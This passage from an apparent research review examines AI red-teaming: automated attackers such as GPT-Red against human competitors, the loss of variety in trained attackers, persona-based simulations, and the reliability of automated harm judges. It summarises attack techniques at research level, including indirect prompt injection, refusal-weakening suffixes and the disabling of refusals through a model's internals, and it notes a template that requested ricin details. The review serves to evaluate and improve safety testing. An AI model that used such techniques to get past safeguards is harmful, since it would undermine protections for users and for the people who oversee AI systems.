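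OpenAI's 13% is probably the average success rate of individual human attacks, not the share of scenarios that the whole crowd could break. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Across all 13 models, 12.8% of the attacks submitted for judging succeeded, which is very close to OpenAI's figure. The paper's collection of successful attacks contains 2,679, with no more than nine for any pairing of model and scenario, so the competitors must have broken at least 298 of the 533 possible pairings, or 56%. That is far above 13%, though GPT-5.1 may have been harder to break than most.

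If so, OpenAI compared a specialist with the average entrant in an open contest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns against this because many competitors are beginners, whose attempts lower the human average. It adds that the cost of an attempt differs greatly between people and programs. In most of the competition's scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give the user no sign of the attack. Unless GPT-Red had to meet the same condition, the two rates measure different things.

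Even so, the result is hard to dismiss. The technical paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), reports a test of GPT-5.5 without any special training as an attacker. With a single attack and no practice on the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human average. It did much better once it could practise, and GPT-Red did better still. For goals set in advance, a good model attacker now beats the typical competitor. A comparison with the best few competitors would be more informative, since Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results.

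AI companies still pay people to attack AI systems. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the same competition ran again several times in 2026, most recently in August, and several companies are sponsoring a three-week public contest with large prizes.

### The forecast that people will fall behind

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. Stronger models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. They measured capability by the share of questions a model got right on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Their typical curve is

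logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and the gap is the logit of the attacker's exam score minus the logit of the target's. When the scores are equal, the gap is 0 and the predicted success rate is 31%.

Panfilov and colleagues tested no human attackers and instead represented one by an assumed exam score of 0.898. Against a target that scores 0.95, the gap in log-odds is −0.77 and the predicted success rate is 11%. If the person attacks as well as a model that scores 0.95, the prediction rises to 31%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumed score, and an exam is a poor guide to how well a professional red-teamer can manipulate a chatbot.

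GPT-Red also shows that attacking skill can improve separately from general ability. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 a much stronger attacker by training it for the job. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework might not capture this kind of jump. They also point out that people learn from one attack to the next and have discovered some widely effective strategies that automated methods tend not to find. The trend among models is convincing, but extending it to people is mostly a guess.

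### Success without variety

Training an attacker to succeed can make its attacks more alike, as DeepMind found with its question-writer in 2022. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) rewarded an attacker only for success. After 12 rounds against a target that never changed, the attacker's score for retained variety had fallen to 0.496. When the target was learning too, the score was still 0.891 at that point, though the attacks narrowed later. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so the reward favoured repeating what had already worked. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), three runs lost 37% to 39% of their variety while success stayed above its starting level.

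Other results also suggest that success and variety are separate. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that successful attacks from its best trained attackers were slightly less varied than those from an untrained model. Rewarding variety directly sometimes improved both variety and success on unfamiliar goals, but caused some training runs to collapse. In *OpenRT* (2026), one method succeeded in 97.5% of attempts on GPT-5.2 with a diversity score of only 0.174, while a method with much more varied attacks succeeded in 11%.

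OpenAI had similar trouble when it trained attackers against a single target, and it trained GPT-Red against many. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse, but they judged the finished model's diversity mainly by reading examples. There is some indirect evidence that GPT-Red covers the kinds of attack people use. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted every human attack from the 2025 competition. But people wrote those attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues say that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

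All of this concerns variety in how attackers pursue a goal. The competition specified the harmful action in every scenario, so a person who noticed a different problem with the target would have earned nothing for it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that the people who build such tests tend to overlook who uses a system and in what context. They also note that most of the datasets are in English and come from institutions in the Global North. All of these datasets can easily omit a prejudice specific to one country.

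### Testing a model for prejudice against oneself

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is about one such prejudice. In South Korea, *jibangdae* is a derogatory word for universities outside the Seoul area, and many people regard their graduates as less able. Employers may rate these graduates lower for identical work, and the stigma also affects friendship, dating and marriage. Because people see a university place as something earned, they can easily mistake this prejudice for a fair judgement of merit.

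Kim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of these universities. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce harmful output about people like them. They made 82 attempts, averaging nearly seven exchanges each, and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

The researchers supplied general prompt templates, and the participants filled them with situations from their own lives. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in one area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. He had the chatbot write a scene in which a parent interviews a tutor from a regional university and then talks about the tutor to a friend. In the chatbot's scene, the parent complained that the tutor looked shabby and lacked confidence, details the participant had not suggested. Another participant set the same prejudice first on a blind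 date, then in a student programme, and then in a company with a new recruit.

Participants also let their feelings guide their questions. They remembered how an insult had felt and asked questions whose answers might feel the same. When a reply made them uneasy in a familiar way, they pressed further. A list of forbidden words couldn't guide a conversation this way.

Some of the replies that participants marked as harmful were quite polite. The most common type, with 35 instances, was a reply that assumed that regional universities are inferior. One reply, for example, said that school pupils see students at top Seoul universities as "successful seniors". Participants also objected when a chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life and advised them to overcome it by their own efforts, which an outsider might consider encouraging.

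In many attempts, the participant told the chatbot to play a prejudiced character, so a prejudiced answer shows only that the chatbot will write such dialogue on request. The 17 instances in which a chatbot added a bias nobody had asked for are more worrying.

### What it cost them and what they gained

Participants answered psychological questionnaires before and after the task. The effect size is Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. A value of 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

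| Measure | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotion | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | |
| Positive emotion | No significant change | |

Collective self-esteem is how people feel about a group they belong to. Participants became less confident that others valued their group and that they were worthy members of it. This is the weakest of the four changes (p = 0.049), and it might not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. The rise in distress is much clearer. Five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One participant said a chatbot's prejudice hurt because "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

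In the interviews, participants described gains: pride in their successful attacks, a more critical view of AI, and a sense of protecting others like them. Most were willing to do it again, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. When an attack failed, some took comfort in the chatbot's refusal to insult them. These accounts are believable, but none of the questionnaires showed an improvement. The study had no comparison group and no follow-up, so it can't show how long the distress lasted, or whether testing for another prejudice would have been just as upsetting.

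Kim and colleagues did not have outsiders or agents attempt the same task, so their results show what people with lived experience can contribute, but not that an agent would have missed it. The chatbots could clearly reproduce the prejudice, since participants marked 25 instances of realistic discriminatory language. An agent playing a regional graduate might use the same ability to attack. It's less clear that the agent would notice when a polite reply was hurtful, partly because models tend to caricature social groups.

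### Who decides what is harmful?

Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which members of the group targeted by a stereotype rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. They don't say how large the difference was. Group members may recognise insults that outsiders miss, or they may notice the same insults and consider them more serious. In either case, a comparison between people and agents could depend on who does the rating.

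Suppose regional graduates and agents hold equally harmful conversations with a chatbot. If the graduates rate their own conversations, while an AI judge with an outsider's standards rates the agents' conversations, the graduates will appear to have found more harm. This problem affects any comparison of Kim and colleagues' 52 successes out of 82 with an automated attack success rate.

### The experiment that is missing

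PersonaTeaming showed that personas can change how often attacks succeed, but nobody with the backgrounds described in the personas attacked the same targets. A direct test would have four sets of attackers try the same version of a chatbot: members of a stigmatised group, people outside it, agents with personas matched to the members, and agents without personas. All of them would be told to look for harm to the stigmatised group, without being given a list of harms.

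Human and simulated attackers would also need the same amount of time. This is hard to arrange because agents could hold thousands of conversations in the roughly 15 hours that Kim and colleagues' participants spent, between them, on 82 attempts. One comparison could therefore match the number of conversations to show whose are more revealing, and another could give both groups the full time to show what an organisation would get in practice.

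Raters should then judge the harms without knowing who found them. Even with the names hidden, a model's prompts may be easy to recognise. Kim and colleagues' participants wrote prompts of about 17 words on average, and a model might write much longer ones. So a neutral editor could reduce each finding to a short description of what the chatbot did. The raters should include both group members and outsiders, and each should see findings from all four sources.

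The experiment would also need two separate teams of group members, because two groups of people might not find the same harms. With only one team to compare against, agents that found half of that team's harms would seem to have failed badly, even if a second team of people would also have found only half.

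## Does a simulation inherit the blind spots of its designers and its model?

A simulation can inherit the blind spots of both, and researchers can rarely tell which caused a particular gap. The designers decide which product the agents consider, who takes part and what counts as harm. The model generates what the participants say. The most direct evidence about designers comes from an experiment that changed only an attacker agent's instructions. The evidence about models comes mostly from research on simulated survey respondents and war-game players, so it applies less directly to red-teaming.

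### Where designers' assumptions enter

Designers make at least seven decisions that affect which harms a simulation can find:

| Decision | Example | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| How to describe the AI use | Fröhling and colleagues describe a toy by its purpose and its users | Harms from making, powering and discarding it |
| Which roles to start with | Zhou and colleagues start with developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators | Harms to people who never use the system |
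| Which attitudes to include | Fröhling's team chose six, from alarmed to enthusiastic | Concerns of people who don't know they are dealing with an AI |
| Which kinds of harm to seek | Feffer and colleagues chose harm to autonomy, body and mind | Financial and environmental harm |
| What to tell the red-teamers | Anthropic told crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" | Harms of a system that works as intended |
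| Who hears whom | Zhou's hierarchy passes risks from senior roles to junior ones | Objections from junior roles |
| Who judges | Feffer's team relied on one model's scores | Harms that this model doesn't recognise |

Even a program that invents its own personas leaves some of these decisions to people. In PersonaTeaming, Deng and colleagues let developers or policymakers choose a persona if they have a particular audience in mind. If the program generates the persona instead, someone still has to choose whether it will be a red-teaming expert or an ordinary user.

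The choice of product matters too. All four products that Fröhling and colleagues studied offer personal support, from companionship to help with dying, so it is unsurprising that social harms dominate their lists.

They describe themselves as three men and one woman with expertise in computer science, AI and data visualisation and backgrounds across Europe and North America, and say this may have affected which products they chose, how they built the agents and which topics they emphasised. Readers can't tell from this general statement which harms are missing, but the list of limitations is more specific. The agents produced few technical risks and no environmental ones. The agents also wrote like managers, using phrases such as "compliance costs" and "regulatory fragmentation", which could draw attention towards regulation and away from people's experience.

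Fröhling and colleagues also doubt that the agents found anything unforeseen, because a language model mostly rearranges what people have already anticipated. This seems to conflict with their claim elsewhere in the paper that agents can find risks nobody has categorised before.

### Changing only the instructions

Feffer and colleagues measured the effect of one of these decisions. They had found thirteen dimensions in their review of 228 exercises. Four concern the text of the instructions: how narrowly it names the risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The rest concern the exercise around it, such as who takes part, what they may attack, how long they have and how the results are scored. Instructions range from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks.

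Human red-teamers also usually get an objective and often a list of things they must not do, whereas agents usually get a role and a goal, often with a statement that no ethical constraints apply to them. Comparing human and simulated red-teamers therefore often means comparing two sets of instructions as well.

For the experiment, the researchers took five templates from real exercises with human participants, run by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. One was Anthropic's 2022 instruction to its crowdworkers, and another came from Kim and colleagues' study of prejudice against regional universities. A language model rewrote each template for three domains of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the low-detail version mentioned only "physical harm", the medium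 one mentioned loss of life, and the high one added instructions for making the poison ricin.

This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 versions. The same small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each version, and an automated procedure refined each one against five targets, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Of these, 20,812 produced usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

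These are the attack success rates by level of detail:

| Domain of harm | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.153 |
| Physical | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.125 |
| Psychological | 0.207 | 0.160 | 0.227 |
| All | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.173 |

The dip in the bottom row is misleading, because medium detail isn't the worst choice in general. More detail lowered success in two of the domains, and the recovery at the high level comes entirely from psychological harm. The effect of detail also varied by target. Success against GLM-5.2 fell from 0.139 to 0.051 once the instructions mentioned loss of life, and adding the poison barely changed it (0.053).

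Feffer and colleagues suggest that a specific instruction may trigger a refusal, while a broad one leaves the attacker more room to search. If so, a vague instruction may succeed more often partly because the attacker can choose easier harms. An organisation worried about one serious harm would learn little from that higher success rate.

Attacks succeeded more often when their templates included worked examples (a rate of 0.217, compared with 0.144 without them) and less often when the templates defined harm (0.151, compared with 0.187 without a definition). Medium-length instructions had a lower success rate (0.149) than short ones (0.180) or long ones (0.192). The researchers think an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition may prompt it to refuse. A definition might still be worth including because it could keep the attacker on the intended harm, which the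 success rate doesn't measure.

The evidence on examples and definitions is much weaker than 20,812 attacks would normally provide. The researchers assigned the domain and level of detail systematically, but examples and definitions came with the templates. The averages imply that about two of the five templates had examples and two had definitions. Each comparison is therefore between two templates and the other three, and the templates also differ in many other ways.

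### How much do instructions matter?

To compare instructions with other choices, Feffer and colleagues estimated how much the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) varied between targets, domains and templates. A shift of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by about 1.31 for targets, 1.24 for domains and 1.16 for templates.

These changes are modest. The average success rate was about 17.2%, or odds of 0.172 / 0.828 = 0.208. Multiplying the odds by 1.31 gives 0.272, or a success rate of 21.4%. The corresponding rates are 20.5% for the domain and 19.4% for the template. The template figure leaves out some of the effect of switching templates, because the statistical model estimated the effects of examples and definitions separately.

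The full statistical model explained about a tenth of the variation in whether attacks succeeded (R² = 0.101). Detail, examples, definitions and length accounted for 0.062, more than the target, domain and template combined. Most of the rest presumably comes from the individual attacks.

The targets were also fairly similar, with three Mistral models and two GLM models, all with publicly available weights. When the researchers targeted an unnamed frontier model, attacks succeeded less often overall, but the instructions had similar effects. The same patterns appeared when that model wrote the attacks. A wider range of targets would probably make the choice of target look more important relative to the instructions.

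Feffer and colleagues conclude that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery", which is probably right, but their experiment doesn't show it. Every instruction named a harm. The researchers measured how often attacks succeeded, but not how many kinds of harm each instruction uncovered or whether some instructions uncovered problems that others missed. Two instructions with the same success rate could uncover entirely different harms, and one with a high rate could uncover the same harm repeatedly. The conclusion rests more on the point that an exercise can't rule out harms that nobody was asked to look for.

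The researchers' own review may have this kind of blind spot. They disclose that they used an AI research tool to brainstorm the thirteen dimensions and that it may have influenced which ones they noticed.

### The missing environmental harms

Fröhling and colleagues tried three models, trained by two different companies, and got almost 2,900 consequences in total. Environmental impacts were "almost entirely absent" with all three, which at first looks like a blind spot in the models.

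But all three models received the same prompts. The definition of a systemic consequence in those prompts covers markets, health, safety, rights and society but doesn't mention the environment. The description of the toy mentions curiosity, comfort and science questions but not electronics or energy. An agent that followed its instructions closely had little reason to think of electronic waste, which both specialists who reviewed the toy's risks later raised.

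Fröhling and colleagues say that the gap probably reflects both the prompts and the models' training data. They could separate the two by adding "the environment" to the definition and running the same models again. If environmental harms then appeared, the models could already produce them and the original wording had kept them out. The researchers could also try a product with a larger physical footprint, such as a fleet of delivery drones.

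Fröhling and colleagues suggest several remedies, including prompts that ask for each category of risk, technical documents about environmental effects, and agents with roles in neglected fields. These would probably work for environmental harms, because people now know to look for them. Fröhling and colleagues could see the gap because their environmental category, one of six, was empty. The same categories would not reveal that a list omitted harms to disabled people, because those harms could fall under several categories and none is specific to them.

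### Caricatured people

Adding a role to a simulation may not bring in a new point of view if the model portrays that person poorly. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed two tests for caricature, individuation and exaggeration. Individuation is whether the persona's answers can be told apart from those of a default persona. A simulated blind user who sounds like any other user fails this test and adds nothing. *Shachi* (2025), which reproduced the test, explains exaggeration as how strongly the answers amplify features associated with the persona. An example is a simulated blind user who brings every question back to blindness.

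Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 was especially prone to caricature when it simulated political and marginalised groups, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. An open-ended request to list a chatbot's harms may count as a general topic, but they did not test simulations that look for harms.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether models imitating a member of a group sound more like actual members or like outsiders imitating them. The studies involved 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities. For each identity, the researchers compared the models' answers with members' own answers and with outsiders' imitations.

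On a question about what it is like to belong to the group, they made 24 comparisons for each identity, one for each combination of six measures and four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. One simulated person with impaired vision began an opinion on immigration by saying they could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

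Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute this imitation of outsiders to training text, which rarely states its author's identity. A phrase like "a blind person" therefore often comes from someone writing about blind people. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which tends to reduce the variety of views the model expresses for a group, a problem they call flattening. They found no tendency to imitate outsiders on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic, but the choice of identity made little difference to the answers on those tasks.

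Those models date from 2023, but newer ones have similar problems. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated answers with real surveys. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study of "digital twins", models that imitate particular people. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, and their correlation with the answers of the people they imitated was at most about 0.2.

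Flattening and caricature can occur together, although *When Synthetic Users Fail* presents its result as the opposite of flattening and *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) describes the two as opposing distortions. Suppose that differences between political groups contribute 1 unit of variance to real people's answers and differences within the groups contribute 9, so politics explains 10% of the total. If a model keeps each group's average answer the same but makes its members nearly identical, reducing the 9 to 0.5, then politics explains 1 / 1.5, or 67%, even though the groups are no further apart. The survey result in *When Synthetic Users Fail* could therefore come partly from flattening individuals, not only from exaggerating the differences between groups.

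This makes agreement between similar agents weak evidence. If ten agents playing parents all worry about screen time, they may be repeating the model's single idea of a parent. A longer description of each parent might not help. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that the problem is treating identity as a fixed attribute, when real people behave differently from one situation to another. It also cites a study in which the models that stuck most closely to their individual personas produced the most polarised populations. In a review that the paper cites, only 35% of 63 persona-based studies reported anything about how representative their personas were.

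Still, red-teaming needs less accurate personas than a survey does. A harm can be worth investigating even if the agent that identified it does not resemble a real parent, and an exaggerated persona might find a harm because it focuses on one concern. Wang and colleagues treat widening the range of responses, as in product testing, as a separate reason to use personas. For that purpose, they suggest varying behaviour or political orientation instead of demographic identity.

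Harms that mainly insiders notice are the more serious problem. Kim and colleagues' participants marked polite replies as hurtful because the replies assumed that regional universities are inferior. A model that portrays graduates of these universities as outsiders imagine them would probably look for insults that outsiders recognise, and so could miss this kind of harm.

### Simulated experts in a war game

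Professional experts might seem easier to simulate, since they write down much of what they know. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a war game in 48 teams. The teams faced a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, with 21 possible actions over two moves. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams with similar backgrounds to the human players, including the teams' discussions as they made their decisions.

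GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions at rates that did not differ significantly from the experts' rates. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. By this count, the weakest model was the most like the experts. But the count treats every action as equally important, and two simulations can match people on most decisions and still differ on the one that starts a war. GPT-3.5's teams, for example, were more likely than the other models' teams to fire at Chinese vessels.

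The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when their instructions required them to debate. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". The players' actions also did not change significantly when the researchers gave everyone on a team the background of a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath".

The war-game result is alarming for anyone who relies on personas to bring in different views, but it is most relevant to simulations in which one prompt produces an entire panel. In the war game, a single model wrote the whole team's conversation. When Fröhling and colleagues ran their agents separately, the agents' attitudes did change the mix of risks and benefits.

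The designers' choices also changed how the simulated teams behaved. Longer conversations led the teams to take more actions and make more aggressive choices. In another comparison, GPT-3.5's teams became more likely to fire when the researchers added the president's three priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

The experts aren't a perfect standard either. The game had no correct answer, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaned towards an American perspective. Experts and models also chose from a fixed set of options. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) did the same when it compared six models with business students in four other crises. Giving both groups the same options makes the comparison fair, but it can't reveal an option that the designers left out, just as attacks based on a list of harmful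 requests can't reveal a harm that isn't on the list.

Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to hold better conversations, and the models they tested are now old. But replacing a model with its successor might preserve some of its habits. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, found strong similarities between the "personalities" of its models and those in an earlier study of a previous generation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, can change a model's decisions. An omission in one run may therefore not be a stable blind spot, and researchers need repeated runs before they attribute it to the model.

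### Do different models miss the same things?

Using several models might not do much to reduce a simulation's blind spots, because the models may share them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave open-ended requests to more than 70 models and found that different models often produced very similar answers, sometimes with long passages in common.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes how much this shows. The original study treated two answers as converging if their embedding similarity was above 0.8. The critics found that 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded this threshold even when the answers expressed different ideas, because answers to the same question naturally resemble one another. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, which leaves some similarity unexplained. The critics also found that prompting could increase variety. They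 don't claim to have settled whether the effect is real.

A later comparison supports using more than one model. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in 13 languages. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. Switching models therefore added more variety than asking one model again, but the models' answers were still more alike than people's.

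None of this directly measures shared blind spots. Two harm lists could both omit environmental harms even if they have little wording in common, and lists with similar wording could still differ in one important entry.

Models may also agree most in how they portray the groups they know least about. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) compared how three models portrayed AI companions of different races. For aggression, the models' scores for an Indigenous persona were within about 5 points of one another, but their scores for a White persona differed by 20.6 points. The study covered only three fairly small models, but its results suggest that mixing models could add the least variety to a simulation's portrayal of groups the models know little about, where variety is most needed.

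### Removing a blind spot or moving it

Letting agents name further stakeholders, as Zhou and colleagues do, makes the list of participants depend less on the designers and more on the model. Every agent answers the same question about who is "significantly impacted by" the system or has influence over it, and the model's answers determine who is added.

Zhou and colleagues already have data that could show what this method misses. Their systems all failed to match the same 136 of the practitioners' 244 risks, whichever roles and networks they used. The matching procedure is probably at fault for some of these. Reading the rest for common themes would show whether the model kept missing a particular kind of harm even when it could add more people.

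Mixing models can remove one model's quirks, but it can't correct a prompt that biases all of them in the same way. To tell these problems apart, researchers could run several prompts on each of several models. If every model misses a harm under one prompt but finds it under others, the blind spot probably comes from the designers who wrote that prompt. If only one model misses the harm, and does so under every prompt, the model is probably the source. This method won't reveal a harm that every combination misses.

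Personas based on real people bring in information from outside the model, but the source of that information matters. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a project that built personas from human-written text and adjusted their mix to match the distribution of personality traits in a global human sample. The resulting set was about 32% closer to that sample than the best earlier one. This did not solve misportrayal or flattening, because a set of personas can have the right mix of personalities and still portray a group as outsiders see it.

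An easier option is to replace a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, because a person's name often appears alongside text that person wrote. Wang and colleagues found that this often made the model's answers more like those of group members, though differences remained.

Deng and colleagues also built a version of PersonaTeaming in which human red-teamers write the personas, and studied how 11 industry practitioners used it. Practitioners may know their product's users better than academic researchers do, but a practitioner who writes a persona for an isolated mother is still guessing what her life is like. The persona may therefore have the practitioner's blind spots instead of the researcher's.

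The mother could write the persona herself. Of these options, that comes closest to removing a blind spot, because she can supply facts that neither the designers nor the model had. The model would still have to fill in whatever she left out, and it could fall back on the stereotype. The organisers would also have to find her, and difficulty recruiting people like her was one reason for using a simulation.

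Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions, or at least describing them on the thirteen dimensions if the full text would be dangerous to publish. Publication lets outsiders find a blind spot, though it doesn't remove it. For example, Fröhling and colleagues published their definition of a systemic consequence, so readers can see that it doesn't mention the environment.

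## How can a simulated finding be checked?

An attacker agent's finding is a response that a judge has labelled harmful, so researchers can check whether the label is right. They can't confirm a stakeholder agent's finding by rereading it, because it is a claim about what might happen to people. The available checks, from weakest to strongest, are repeating the run, comparing the judge's labels with human labels, having experts rate the findings blind, looking for documented incidents, and seeing whether the harm later occurs.

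### Repeating the run

Repeating a run shows whether a result was a fluke. If a chatbot encourages a simulated user to skip medication, researchers can replay the conversation 100 times and count how often that happens. A few replays provide little evidence. If the chatbot gives that reply 1% of the time, five replays have a 95% chance of missing it (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95), but a 1% failure rate would affect many users of a popular product.

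A judge that mislabels a reply will probably mislabel it again, so repetition can't show that the reply was harmful. Repetition is even less useful for checking lists of harms. Fröhling and colleagues' 30 runs produced a very stable mix of risks for each product, but a model can repeat a mistaken idea in every run as easily as a sound one.

### Checking the judge against people

Researchers usually leave the labelling to software, often without saying what should count as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five had their own definition of harm, and 23 had none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever an existing model classifies as harmful.

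Wan and colleagues then ran eight evaluators from this literature on the same responses. The simplest, lexical matching, counts a response as a successful attack if it contains none of 37 phrases such as "I cannot". The HarmBench classifier checks whether the response is a clear instance of what the attacker requested, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 checks whether the text is unsafe. OpenAI's Moderation tool scores the response alone and has no category for misinformation. The other four evaluators were GPT-4o with different prompts, ranging from a bare request for a harm rating to a set of detailed rules.

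The responses came from two old Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Each received 520 harmful requests, with an automatically generated string of text attached to weaken its refusals. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses by hand and counted 48 successful attacks. These are the results for five of the evaluators (the last column follows from the published counts):

| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms | False share of flagged responses |
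|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| Lexical matching | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 78% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 17% |

All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the responses, or 89%, but in 918 of those cases they agreed that the attack had failed. They disagreed about the other 112, including 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled as successes. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, ranged from 0.81 for GPT-4o with yes-or-no criteria to 0.21 for OpenAI's tool.

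The choice of evaluator can also reverse a ranking. Llama 3 looked safer than Llama 2 according to the HarmBench classifier and more vulnerable according to OpenAI's tool, while the human labels showed no significant difference. The classifier missed 14 cases in which Llama 3 complied with requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged 32 apparent refusals, mostly of requests to make bombs or other weapons. But the classifier's gap was not significant after a correction for multiple tests, and the other six evaluators put the two models within a percentage point of each other.

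Some disagreements come from different definitions of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's tool flagged it for violence, but the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish complying with a request from producing something that could cause harm. They counted any response to a weapons request that offered steps, even unworkable ones, but counted fake news only if a harmful result was plausible. Another team could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, and one person did all the labelling, so the labels are useful for comparison but not definitive.

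Even with one judge and one set of ratings, the success rate depends on the cutoff. Wan and colleagues found a rate of 4.6% when they counted ratings of 3 or more out of 5 as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only ratings of 5.

Large differences remain despite these problems. The researchers also tried disabling refusals by altering the models' internal workings. This method succeeded 66% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and evaluator, and every evaluator ranked it far above the attached text. Differences of a point or two, such as the one-point gap between PersonaTeaming's stay-at-home mother persona and no persona, deserve much less trust.

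### Why rare harms produce false alarms

Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's responses are truly harmful, and that the judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. This is what happens, on average, with 1,000 responses:

| | Truly harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 47.5 | 92.5 |
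| Not flagged | 5 | 902.5 | 907.5 |

About half of the flagged responses (47.5 / 92.5 = 51%) are false alarms, and the measured success rate is 9.25%, nearly twice the true rate. The judge still classifies 94.75% of the responses correctly, slightly fewer than a judge that never flagged anything would.

If half of the responses were harmful, the same judge would correctly flag 475 and wrongly flag only 25. The share of flags that are false alarms therefore rises as targets become safer. An attacker agent that learns from the judge's scores may raise that share further, because a prompt that triggers a false alarm gets the same score as one that draws out real harm.

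People can read all the flagged responses, about 93 in this example, and keep only the real failures. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged responses to estimate how many harmful ones the judge missed.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a general formula for the effect of a judge's errors. If α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it flags, then

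expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Researchers who know TPR and FPR can solve this equation for the true rate, α. In the example, α = (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05. This corrects the overall rate but doesn't show which labels are wrong.

It also requires separate values of TPR and FPR for each target. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems on which half of all attacks truly succeed, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge misses more of the real harm on the first and raises more false alarms on the second. In a similar real case, Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often misclassified a safe behaviour peculiar to Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

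### When two success rates can be compared

Even with a perfect judge, two success rates may count different things. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that rates can be compared only if the quantities they estimate are meaningful to compare and are measured accurately.

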